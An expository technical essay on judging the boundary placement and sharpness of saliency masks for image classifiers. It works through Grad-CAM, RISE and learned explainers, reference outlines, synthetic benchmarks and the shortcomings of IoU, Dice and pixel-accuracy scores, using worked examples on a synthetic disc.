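# Judging the boundary quality and sharpness of saliency masks: what segmentation metrics miss and what can be used instead

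## What an explanation mask is, and what boundary quality and sharpness mean

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "train". The scores don't show which parts of the image produced them. A saliency map is an array of values, one per pixel, meant to show how much each pixel matters to the classifier's output. Any procedure that produces such a map for a given classifier and image is an attribution method.

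A saliency map can help explain a classifier's mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, also detected a cow. Their saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The classifier recognised only the white animals as sheep, and the researchers suspected that its training data held few black ones.

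Attribution methods differ in where they get their values. Gradient methods, such as the one in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), compute how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Activation methods use the network's internal responses. The best known is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It takes the feature maps of a late layer (grids of numbers that show where the network has detected some pattern), weights each by its influence on the class score, adds them up, and drops negative values. Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the score changes. RISE, for instance, hides random parts of the image many times and averages the random masks, weighting each by the score for the parts left visible. Learned explainers are second networks trained to produce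 the map in a single pass, as in Dabkowski and Gal's *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). They are fast to use, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that they add another model whose validity needs checking.

An explanation mask is a saliency map with values from 0 to 1 that its makers intend to lay over the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wrote the operation down for each pixel u, where x is the image, m the mask and μ an average colour:

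edited image(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ

A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with the flat colour, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. Fong and Vedaldi also tried random noise and blurring instead of the flat colour.

Any saliency map looks like a mask once it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and evaluators routinely do this. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) rescales every map before computing a score. The rescaled values have a different origin from those of a true mask. In a mask fitted by editing the image, 0.5 stands for a pixel at half strength, and the classifier has responded to images edited in that way. In a rescaled gradient map, 0.5 means only that the value is halfway between the smallest and largest values in that image's map.

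### Why resolution limits the edge

Many saliency maps begin on a grid much coarser than the image, because a convolutional classifier's feature maps shrink in deeper layers. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, Domeniconi and colleagues give 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 as typical sizes for the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM users normally take their map from this layer and then have to enlarge it to match the image. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square 32 pixels wide.

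Maps are usually enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which places each cell's value at the cell's centre and interpolates linearly between neighbouring centres. In a row of cells with the values 1, 1, 0, 0, the centres of the second and third cells are 32 pixels apart, so the enlarged map falls from 1 to 0 over 32 pixels, however abrupt the change was in what the network detected. No map from this grid can fall from 1 to 0 faster along a row or column, but it can fall more slowly. With the values 1, 0.5, 0, the fall takes 64 pixels. A 14 by 14 grid halves these widths to 16 and 32 pixels.

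Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each cell's value into all its pixels, so values do not change gradually between cells. This produces squares with abrupt edges that can lie only on the grid lines, 32 pixels apart, regardless of where the object ends. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a Grad-CAM map of a bald eagle enlarged in both ways, and describes distortion and noise that are worse in the nearest-neighbour version. The choice of interpolation alone can therefore make a blurred map crisp without adding any information about the image.

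Both kinds of enlargement also rely on the doubtful assumption that a cell describes the patch of image directly beneath it. *FAME* (2026), which proposes a pixel-level method, finds that the receptive field of such cells (the region of the image that can influence them) is much larger in deep networks than Grad-CAM-type methods assume.

Other families have the same limit, sometimes by design. Petsiuk and colleagues draw their random masks on a small grid and enlarge them bilinearly, because masking pixels independently can provoke erratic changes in the classifier's score. They note that the final map is smooth as a result. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a mask of 28 by 28, enlarge it eightfold and then blur it. They had found that optimising a mask with no constraint on its shape tends to exploit quirks of the network, for example by adding sharp artificial structures to a patch of sky instead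 of removing a pole. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer works at a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction, 56 by 56 for a 224-pixel input, so its cells are only 4 pixels wide. Pure gradient maps have a separate value for every pixel, so they avoid the limit, but they are noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out. They tend to be a scatter of bright points, with no continuous edge to compare with an outline.

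Much recent work tries to get around this. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives, lists high-resolution variants among its largest groups. Domeniconi and colleagues multiply maps from several layers, so that a shallow layer of, say, 56 by 56 supplies detail and the deeper layers suppress its noise. *JAFAR* (2025) uses a trained network to enlarge the feature maps from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before applying Grad-CAM, and presents the resulting maps as noticeably sharper and more accurate than those from other enlargement methods. It supports that comparison with a page of example images.

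### The claim about metrics

This kind of claim appeared early in work on learned explainers. Dabkowski and Gal called their masks "sharp and precise" and considered them good enough to serve as object segmentations, referring readers to a figure for support. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a new small network for each image and say that their method yields "sharp boundaries rather than fuzzy heatmaps".

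In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a network called the Explainer to produce masks for a classifier whose weights they kept fixed. The Explainer uses DeepLabV3, an architecture normally used for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in an image to a class. It outputs one mask per class at the full resolution of the image, with values between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers merged the masks of the classes present in an image by taking the largest value at each pixel, then multiplied the image by the result. They ran the classifier on both the part of the image that the mask kept and the part that it removed. The training objective rewarded masks for which the classifier still predicted the right classes from the kept part and was as uncertain as possible about the removed part. Further terms kept the masks small and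 smooth, and one combination of these terms favours abrupt transitions. The Explainer learned only from the image labels and the classifier's responses, without any object outlines. The team tested it with two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on the standard photograph datasets PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014.

Stalder and colleagues began their experiments section by observing that these masks change so abruptly from background to foreground that they are effectively binary, and that they closely follow the boundaries of regions. They wrote that common objective metrics "may fail to convey this", so they compared the masks visually with those from five other methods. They later scored all the methods with measures that included pixel accuracy and overlap with human-drawn outlines.

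If the metrics don't capture the two qualities for which the method stands out, a score on them is not evidence for or against those qualities. Stalder and colleagues did not explain which metrics they meant or why these would fail, and they did not measure either quality directly. Their claim is plausible, but it also suits anyone whose masks look better than they score. We can check it by looking at how each metric is calculated. Stalder and colleagues mention the two qualities together, but a mask can have either without the other, so we need to separate them first.

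### Two properties and three test masks

Boundary adherence is how close the mask's edge is to the edge of a reference region, so measuring it requires choosing a reference. A blurred mask also requires a convention for where its edge is, and the natural one is the line where the mask's value crosses 0.5.

Sharpness is how narrow the band is where the mask's values go from near 0 to near 1. It is measured from the mask alone, without a reference, so a sharp mask can still outline the wrong part of the image.

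Stalder and colleagues' own comments on competing methods supply a case of each combination, though these are judgements by eye from people with a method of their own to promote:

- Sharp and well placed is how they describe most of their own masks. They concede exceptions, such as a mask for "horse" that spreads over the bars below the animal.
- Sharp and badly placed describes the masks they obtained by training their own network with Dabkowski and Gal's objective. The transitions were abrupt, but the masks tended to leak over the borders of the objects.
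- Blurred and well placed is their verdict on Grad-CAM for ResNet-50 on the COCO images, where they found its maps accurate but very smooth.
- Blurred and badly placed fits what they report of RISE with VGG-16 on the same collection: several over-smoothed patches that were hard to interpret.

It is hard to tell from photographs what affects a score, because their masks differ in many ways at once. An artificial image is easier to control. The one used here is 224 by 224 pixels, and its only object is a centred disc with a radius of 50 pixels, which also serves as the reference mask. The disc covers about 16 percent of the image and would be only about three cells across on the 7 by 7 grid of a late convolutional layer. Three explanation masks for the disc, all centred on the same point, are compared.

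Mask A is a sharp disc of radius 55. Its value is 1 inside that radius and 0 outside, so it contains the whole object plus a rim of background 5 pixels wide.

Mask B is blurred. Its value is 1 up to a radius of 30, then falls linearly to 0 at a radius of 70. Between those radii, its value at a distance r from the centre is (70 − r) / 40, which is 0.5 at the object's true edge, r = 50.

Mask C is a sharp disc of radius 41. It contains no background, but it misses a 9-pixel-wide ring just inside the object's edge.

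| Mask | Shape | Where the value passes 0.5 | Distance from the object's edge | Width of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sharp disc, radius 55 | radius 55 | 5 pixels outside | a single step |
| B | 1 at radius 30, falling linearly to 0 at radius 70 | radius 50 | none | 40 pixels |
| C | sharp disc, radius 41 | radius 41 | 9 pixels inside | a single step |

Each of the three masks resembles the output of real methods. Mask A is a crisp mask that extends slightly past the object's border. Mask B is roughly what an enlarged 7 by 7 map looks like at its best, though its 40-pixel transition is somewhat wider than the 32-pixel minimum for such a grid. Mask C is a crisp mask that covers the object's core but misses its rim. A sharp disc of radius 50 would be perfect in both boundary quality and sharpness. Mask B pushed outward by 20 pixels, so that it fell from 1 at radius 50 to 0 at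 radius 90, would be poor in both.

By the 0.5 convention, mask B has the best-placed edge of the three, but it is the only one that is not sharp. Masks A and C are equally sharp, and A's edge is closer to the object's edge than C's is. A metric that measured only boundary adherence would therefore rank them B, A, C, while one that measured only sharpness would tie A and C and rank B last.

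## Choosing what to compare the mask with

Ranking the three test masks by boundary adherence was easy because the object is a disc with a known radius. Photographs don't come with a known boundary, so the evaluator has to choose a reference mask, and any error in that mask directly affects the boundary score. Most papers use object outlines drawn by people. A few use artificial images built so that the researchers know in advance which pixels carry the evidence for each class.

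### Outlines drawn by people

Outlines are plentiful because research on segmentation needs them. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, score their own attribution method on three widely used collections:

- ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images from 445 classes, all taken from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- The 2017 validation set of COCO has 5,000 images and 80 classes.
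- The 2012 validation set of PASCAL VOC has 1,449 images and 20 classes.

Some evaluations are much smaller. Stalder and colleagues used the 210 VOC 2007 test images that have pixel-level outlines, and 1,000 COCO images picked at random from more than 41,000, because some of the competing methods take a long time to run. In medicine, the reference would be a specialist's outline, for example of a skin lesion. Domeniconi and colleagues say a coarse map isn't enough in dermatology, because a doctor may need to judge how irregular a lesion's border is.

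When a photograph contains several objects, the evaluator must choose which outlines to compare the mask with. Barkan and colleagues include every annotated object in a COCO image in the reference, so a mask for "horse" scores lower for leaving out the rider. Stalder and colleagues avoid this mismatch by merging the masks of all the classes present before comparing them with the merged outlines. However, this removes the border between horse and rider from the reference, so separating the two exactly does not raise a mask's score.

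Some evaluators compare masks with something coarser than an outline. The *FAME* paper measures overlap with ImageNet's bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects. For the test disc, the bounding box is a square with sides of 100 pixels, whose corners lie about 21 pixels outside the disc. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. Measured against the box, a mask that matches the disc perfectly has an IoU of 0.79, while Mask A, which extends 5 pixels too far all round, gets 0.84. Bounding boxes are therefore unsuitable for judging boundaries, because a mask that spills over the object's edge can score higher than one that follows it exactly.

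Drawn outlines are better, but they vary in quality. In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) used masks from LVIS to study how segmentation scores respond to boundary errors. LVIS has the same images as COCO but more careful outlines, so anyone scoring explanation masks on COCO photographs could use it too. Its outlines are polygons, so their precision depends on how many corners the annotator placed. If someone traced the test disc with eight evenly spaced corners on its edge, the straight sides would cut up to 3.8 pixels into the object. With sixteen corners, the error would be at most about 1 pixel.

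Even careful annotators differ. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two people's contours of the same object were seldom further apart than 1 percent of the image diagonal, whatever the object's size. They looked for the same pattern in LVIS, where some objects have two independent annotations. In their example, one object is a fridge and the other is a wing less than a hundredth of its area, yet up close the two annotations of each object differ by a similar distance. They think this is probably because the annotation tool lets people zoom in while they draw. They also use agreement between annotators to set the tolerance of their own boundary measure.

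For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the diagonal is 224 × √2, or about 317 pixels, and 1 percent of that is about 3 pixels. (Most photographs are larger when people annotate them. In a photograph of 640 by 480 the same 1 percent is 8 pixels, which shrinks to between 3 and 4 when the image is squeezed into the smaller square.) Three pixels sounds negligible next to the 32-pixel cells of a typical Grad-CAM map, but it matters when the masks are good. Suppose that three annotators outline the test disc, one of them 3 pixels too tightly, one exactly and one 3 pixels too loosely:

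| Radius of the drawn outline | Edge of mask A | Edge of mask B | Edge of mask C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 8 pixels outside | 3 pixels outside | 6 pixels inside | B, C, A |
| 50 | 5 pixels outside | on the outline | 9 pixels inside | B, A, C |
| 53 | 2 pixels outside | 3 pixels inside | 12 pixels inside | A, B, C |

Each annotator produces a different ranking, though the masks are the same. Over hundreds of images, random drawing errors will largely cancel out, but a consistent habit won't. If the annotators of a dataset tend to draw slightly outside the object, methods whose masks extend past the edge will score too well compared with methods whose masks stop short of it. A difference of 1 or 2 pixels between two methods on such data is weak evidence about which follows the object better.

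### Plausibility and faithfulness

The main objection to comparing masks with human outlines is that even a perfect outline marks where the object is, while an explanation mask is meant to mark what the classifier used. Researchers call agreement with the region people consider relevant "plausibility" and agreement with what the classifier actually uses "faithfulness". A mask can both match the outline and be faithful only when the classifier relies on the whole object and nothing else.

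In Stalder and colleagues' own examples, the masks often don't match the object's outline. Their masks for animals tend to cover the head, which they attribute to training photographs in which the head is nearly always visible. For a picture of a train, every method they compared marked the tracks as well. Most training pictures of trains contain tracks, so the classifier had presumably learned to treat them as a sign of a train. For a picture of a boat, one method marked mostly the boat, Grad-CAM marked only the water, and their own mask covered some of each. Comparing these masks with an outline of the boat can't show which one correctly marks what the classifier relied on.

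Domeniconi and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which every training x-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier would learn to look for the cross, so a map that highlights the cross would correctly show what the classifier uses, even though a doctor would call it a bad map.

If a classifier recognises the test disc from its central part and ignores everything beyond a radius of 41 pixels, mask C is exactly right, and its 9-pixel error comes from the choice of reference. If the classifier instead relies on the contrast along the disc's rim, it also needs to see a little background, and mask A might be more faithful.

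Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar argue in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2022) that scoring a saliency map against human expectations confuses whether the explanation is correct with whether the model is. Their example is a baseball bat classifier that responds to a hitter and a glove instead of the bat. A correct map would highlight the hitter and glove and leave out the bat, so it would score badly. High accuracy on test images does not rule out this kind of error, because the test images usually contain the same accidental associations as the training images. Finding such associations is one of the main reasons to compute saliency maps.

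Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume an ideal mask covers the whole object, and that this is wrong where the classifier needs only a face. They argue that several metrics taken together still allow a standardised assessment. The assessment is standardised in that every method is scored against the same outlines. But three of their four metrics compare the mask with those outlines, so combining them does not cancel the error. Only the fourth uses the classifier, weighing its confidence against the size of the mask. When discussing their pictures, they also credit the method for marking train tracks, as a way to detect unintended biases quickly. This is in some tension with their scores, which count every pixel of track as a mistake.

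Barkan and colleagues concede that better segmentation does not necessarily mean better explanation, and say they report segmentation scores for completeness, because earlier papers did. *FAME* makes a similar concession about IoU, arguing that not all parts of an object matter for classification. Its results partly support this. Another method, FullGradCAM, had the highest overlap with the boxes, but the FAME method did best when the researchers removed the top-ranked 10 or 30 percent of pixels and measured the damage to the classifier's output.

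Human outlines can still test the claim by Stalder and colleagues that their masks closely follow the boundaries of regions, because that claim is about the image and doesn't depend on what the classifier uses. But a mask that covers only a dog's head follows the dog's outline around the ears and muzzle, then cuts across the neck, where the human outline has no edge. Both the cut and the missing body lower the boundary score. A high score is therefore good evidence that the mask follows the object, but a low score could mean either that the mask is imprecise or that it precisely covers something smaller.

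### Artificial images with known evidence

The way around this is to make images in which only certain pixels can help with the classification. Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) drew filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, giving six classes and reference masks that are exact to the pixel. They varied the colour, size, angle and position of the shapes, made some very small to challenge blob-like maps, and placed them on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same pool of backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the class, and the test images use backgrounds that are absent from the training set.

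The networks reached about 99 percent accuracy on the test images. The researchers infer from this that the networks rely on the shapes. That inference is sound, but they also assume that the region each network uses matches the reference. This is doubtful where edges matter, because a network can separate squares from circles by their corners alone. A network can tell an empty circle from a filled one only by what lies inside the line, so the inside is evidence even though it shows only background. A reference that marked only the drawn line would also leave out this evidence.

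Kim and colleagues check their networks more closely. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4. A rule sets each image's label. Under one rule, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present, and the letter is irrelevant. The researchers train a network on these labelled images, then test it on new images that differ in a single object, to confirm that its answer changes when the correct label changes and stays the same otherwise. This establishes which objects the network uses but not which pixels of a box it uses, so the same doubt about corners applies.

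They found that methods can fail to pick out the right object among three white shapes, which is a more basic problem than poor edges. When the rule depended on one object, most of the methods they tested put more than half of their attribution on that object, though plain gradients and three related methods did not. As irrelevant objects appeared in the image, attribution shifted towards them, even though the network's rule had not changed. When the rule involved several objects, every method did worse, and none reached an average IoU of 0.5 with the correct region. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds lowered the scores further.

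FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, tests explanations at an even coarser level, that of whole bird parts. As Domeniconi and colleagues describe it, the score is based on removing parts that might matter for telling species apart and comparing the change in the classifier's output with the importance the explanation gives each part. A mask can therefore blur or overshoot the edge of a part without changing the score much.

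### A network with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the doubt about corners to all benchmarks in which only the images are designed. Several models can reach the same accuracy on the same data while using different information. In one experiment, the designed evidence consisted of objects in the middle of the image and objects near its edge. The trained network classified every training image correctly but had learned to ignore the objects in the middle. A reference that included them would have been wrong, and checking the network's accuracy would not have revealed the error. The paper criticises several benchmarks on these grounds, including CLEVR-XAI, a set of artificial scenes by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022). The same objection applies equally to the later dataset of shapes.

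Their solution is to leave out training and set the weights of the network themselves. The task is to name the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. The first part of the network detects colours. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, and a target colour (R, G, B), it computes

C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I equals 1 if the value matches the target exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Three matches give 3 − 2 = 1. Two or fewer give 0. The rest of the network adds up the detections for each colour and turns the totals into class scores. Every pixel of the target colour therefore raises the total by the same amount, wherever it lies in its patch, and background pixels contribute nothing. Pixels of the competing colours count against the target. Here, the edge of a patch is the edge of the evidence by construction,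 which is what a test of boundaries needs.

Zhang and colleagues score a map by adapting precision and recall to continuous values. Precision is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the amount of attribution on relevant pixels divided by the number of those pixels. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and a method passes if it reaches 0.5.

Grad-CAM had high recall on the pixels that favoured the target class, but enlarging its map to the size of the image blurred it, which lowered its precision. The network's evidence had abrupt edges, so the blur came from the attribution method rather than from what the classifier saw. Zhang and colleagues considered it unfair to hold Grad-CAM and two other smooth methods to a pixel-exact standard, so they compared them with a smoothed version of the reference, and all three passed. This is reasonable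 for testing whether a map finds the right region, but not for testing sharpness, because smoothing the reference blurs the edges that the map is supposed to reproduce.

A pixel-exact reference also helps little if the score ignores the edge. The table applies the scores from these three benchmarks to the test masks, with the unsmoothed disc as reference. Cosine similarity, which Domeniconi and colleagues use, treats the mask and the reference as two long lists of numbers and equals 1 when they are proportional. Kim and colleagues blur each map, keep only its highest-valued pixels, as many as there are in the object, and compute IoU on those. They also report the share of attribution inside the region, which for masks like these equals Zhang and colleagues' precision.

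| Score | Benchmark | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Domeniconi and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| IoU after blurring and keeping the top pixels | Kim and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of attribution inside the region | Kim and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| F1 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The row of perfect scores comes from the procedure. A wide enough Gaussian blur makes all three masks fade evenly from the same centre, so the 7,854 highest-valued pixels always form a disc of radius 50, which is the object itself. The share of attribution inside the region is perfect for mask C, although C misses a third of the object. Cosine similarity happens to rank the masks in the same order as boundary adherence, with the blurred mask first, and F1 is almost the same for the blurred mask and the one that falls 9 pixels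 short. All three masks score well above the pass mark of 0.5.

These scores can detect maps that highlight the wrong place, as they were designed to. To test edges, an evaluator could keep the images and exact references but replace the score with one that measures only the boundary. AttributionLab suits this best of the three, because only its reference is certain down to the pixel. Its weakness is that, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one. They present their test as a way to catch unfaithful methods, so passing it does not show that a method is faithful elsewhere. A method that draws clean edges around patches of flat colour may still fail on fur, shadows or water.

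## What overlap and accuracy scores reward

With a reference mask in hand, most evaluators borrow their scores from semantic segmentation. For two binary masks, these scores come down to counting pixels. True positives (TP) are object pixels that the explanation mask includes, and false negatives (FN) are object pixels it misses. False positives (FP) are background pixels it includes, and true negatives (TN) are background pixels it leaves out. Four scores are common:

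- Pixel accuracy, in its usual sense, is the share of all pixels that the mask gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- Mask IoU is the intersection over union of two binary masks: TP / (TP + FP + FN). True negatives don't enter into it.
- Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For binary masks it is identical to the F1 score.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average over all pixels of |m − g|, where m is the mask's value and g the reference's.

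Some of these scores carry the same information. For binary masks, MAE is 1 minus accuracy, because each wrong pixel adds 1 to the total error and each right one adds 0. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar conversion between IoU and Dice, IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). One rises whenever the other does, so on a single image they always rank masks in the same order. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues, 2025) compared relatives of Grad-CAM on brain scans. The best Dice score was about 0.57 and the best IoU about 0.40, which is consistent with the formula.

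A mean Dice over many images doesn't convert exactly to a mean IoU. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports a mean Dice of 0.384 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on brain tumours. That converts to an IoU of 0.238, but the reported mean IoU is 0.259. Images with good overlap count for relatively more in the IoU average, so two methods with close results can rank in a different order on the two scores.

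Applied to the test masks, the four scores give:

| Score | Mask A | Mask B, binarised at 0.5 | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 96.7% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Mask IoU | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Dice | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MAE | 3.3% | 0% | 5.1% |

The masks rank B, A, C in every row, which is the order of boundary adherence. Sharpness has no effect because the threshold turns B's 40-pixel fade into a clean step at radius 50. MAE can also be computed without the threshold. The fade then counts as error, which raises B's MAE to 6.3 percent, the worst of the three. Soft IoU, a version of IoU for continuous masks, also penalizes the fade.

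The scores match boundary adherence here only because all three masks are discs with the same centre as the object. Mask A has 1,649 false positives and no false negatives. A mask that followed the disc exactly but included a stray square of about 41 by 41 pixels in a corner of the image would have the same counts, and so the same four scores. Likewise, mask C scores the same as a mask with an exact outer edge and a hole about 29 pixels in radius in the middle. Reinke and colleagues draw five masks with quite different shapes but identical Dice and IoU scores. None of these scores uses the position of a wrong pixel, so they can't distinguish a misplaced edge from an error elsewhere.

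### Three formulas called pixel accuracy

Papers use "pixel accuracy" for at least three different quantities. The reproduction study *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) defines it as true positives divided by all pixels in the image. Cheng and colleagues define it as the share of the reference that the mask covers, TP / (TP + FN). They report that the first PASCAL VOC segmentation contest used this score in 2007, before the organisers switched to Mask IoU.

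The choice makes a large difference for the test disc. The table includes an empty mask (0 everywhere) and a full mask (1 everywhere).

| Definition of pixel accuracy | Mask A | Mask C | Empty mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pixels over all pixels | 96.7% | 94.9% | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| True positives over all pixels | 15.7% | 10.5% | 0% | 15.7% |
| True positives over reference pixels | 100% | 67.2% | 0% | 100% |

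Under the second and third definitions, mask A ties with a mask that marks the whole image, because neither formula penalises false positives. The highest possible score under the second definition also depends on the size of the object, and even a perfect mask of this disc can't score above 15.7 percent. Kurek and colleagues may mean the sum of the true positives for the object and the background, which would give the usual definition, but their formula doesn't specify this.

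"Mean IoU" is ambiguous too. Kurek and colleagues average the IoU of the object and the IoU of the background. An empty mask gets 0 for the disc and 0.84 for the background, so its mean is 0.42. Stalder and colleagues use the same name for the IoU of the object alone, averaged over images, which gives an empty mask a score of 0.

Such confusion can spread. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known 2018 contest on outlining cells whose organisers called their score "mean average precision" but replaced the formula for precision with the one for IoU. Influential later papers copied the name. The same team examined 138 biomedical image analysis contests from 2018 to 2022 and found that 24 percent based their choice of metric on common practice. A pixel accuracy or mean IoU score therefore means little without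 its formula, and comparing such scores between papers is risky.

### Why large objects hide edge errors

When an object doubles in width, its contour doubles in length but its area quadruples. An edge error of fixed width produces wrong pixels roughly in proportion to the contour, while the correct pixels inside grow with the area. For a disc of radius R and a mask that extends e pixels too far all round,

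IoU = R² / (R + e)²

which is roughly 1 − 2e/R when e is small. The same 5-pixel error gives very different scores:

| Radius of the object | Mask IoU | Pixel accuracy | Pixel accuracy of an empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 50 (mask A) | 0.83 | 96.7% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 93.6% | 37.4% |

IoU rises with the size of the object. Pixel accuracy falls, because the number of wrong pixels grows while the total number of pixels in the image stays the same. The 98.6 percent accuracy on the smallest disc is only 1.1 points higher than the 97.5 percent for a mask that marks nothing.

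Outlines drawn by people show the same effect. The outlines from Cheng and colleagues' two annotators were about equally far apart on the fridge and the wing, but their Mask IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. An explanation mask that scored 0.81 on the wing would match one annotator's outline as well as the other annotator's does, but the same score on the fridge would mean a visibly poor edge.

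Cheng and colleagues also measured how much detail a mask can lose with little effect on the standard score. They cropped the human-drawn masks in COCO to the object, shrank each one to 28 by 28 pixels, enlarged it again by bilinear interpolation and binarised the result. Then they computed average precision, which here counts a mask as correct if its IoU passes a threshold and averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels in area, the coarse masks still scored 95.0 out of 100. Because the grid covers only the object, it is finer than a 28 by 28 grid over the whole image, and most saliency maps start from a grid even coarser than that.

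Real predictions show a similar pattern. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Mask R-CNN, a widely used segmentation network, produced a blobby outline of a horse and still got an IoU of 89 percent. Two newer networks with visibly better edges raised the score by only 3 and 8 percent. Cheng and colleagues argue that a stricter pass mark for IoU would not help, because the same error would lower the scores of small objects too much.

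An average over a dataset mixes these cases. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, advises grouping results by object size when sizes vary, and adding a boundary-based score for small structures with noisy references. Grouping makes the comparison fairer, but within each group IoU still doesn't distinguish edge errors from errors elsewhere.

### Too large or too small

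IoU and accuracy also depend on whether a mask is too large or too small. Discs of radius 45 and 55 both miss the edge of the test object by 5 pixels. The larger disc has the higher IoU, 0.83 against 0.81, but the smaller has the higher accuracy, 97.0 percent against 96.7. The gap in IoU widens with the error. A disc whose radius is 20 pixels too large has an IoU of 0.51, against 0.36 for one whose radius is 20 pixels too small. Reinke and colleagues (2021) point out that Dice also gives a higher score to a mask that is one layer of pixels too large than to one that is a layer too small.

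There is a simple rule behind this. Suppose that someone adds a patch of pixels to a binary mask, and a share p of the patch lies on the object. Accuracy improves if p is more than one half. For a mask whose current IoU is J, the IoU improves whenever

p > J / (1 + J)

Adding a patch to an imperfect mask can raise its IoU even if less than half of the patch is foreground. At an IoU of 0.9, more than 47% of the patch must be foreground, so careless additions are likely to lower the score. At an IoU of 0.4, the threshold falls to 29%, so expanding a poor mask can raise its score even when more than two-thirds of the added area is background.

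### A table of scores from 2022

This rule helps explain the results of Stalder and colleagues, who scored their own masks and those of five other methods against the merged human outlines. They computed each score per image on the continuous masks and averaged over the images. Besides Grad-CAM and RISE, the comparison included Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the region of a given size that affects the class score most, and iGOS++, which optimises a mask for each image separately. The fifth, RTIS, is their own network trained with Dabkowski and Gal's objective. They also scored an empty mask and a full one as sanity checks. With VGG-16 as the classifier, the results were:

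| Mask | IoU, VOC | Accuracy, VOC | IoU, COCO | Accuracy, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 66.29 | 0 | 70.39 |
| Full | 33.71 | 33.71 | 29.61 | 29.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.78 | 70.53 | 25.63 | 66.31 |
| RISE | 28.62 | 56.98 | 25.50 | 52.35 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 34.95 | 63.91 | 29.23 | 57.01 |
| iGOS++ | 24.05 | 70.17 | 20.35 | 68.70 |
| RTIS | 39.94 | 59.63 | 31.16 | 39.18 |
| Stalder and colleagues' Explainer | 38.04 | 74.60 | 31.59 | 69.90 |

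RTIS has the best IoU on VOC, ahead of the Explainer, yet Stalder and colleagues describe its masks as leaking over the borders of objects. With ResNet-50, it has the best IoU and the worst accuracy on both datasets. The Explainer comes first in IoU only on COCO with VGG-16, by less than half a point. RTIS can have both leaking masks and the best IoU if IoU doesn't measure how closely a mask follows an object, and the arithmetic suggests that it doesn't. At scores around 0.4, spilling over the border lowers IoU only slightly and often raises it. Stalder and colleagues also remark that IoU may favour very large masks.

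The full mask contains no information about the image, but its IoU is higher than those of Grad-CAM, RISE and iGOS++ with both classifiers and on both datasets. On COCO with ResNet-50 it also beats the Explainer, 29.61 to 27.42. Its IoU is the average share of an image that the reference covers, about a third on VOC, so any method that marks a small part of a large object is at a disadvantage.

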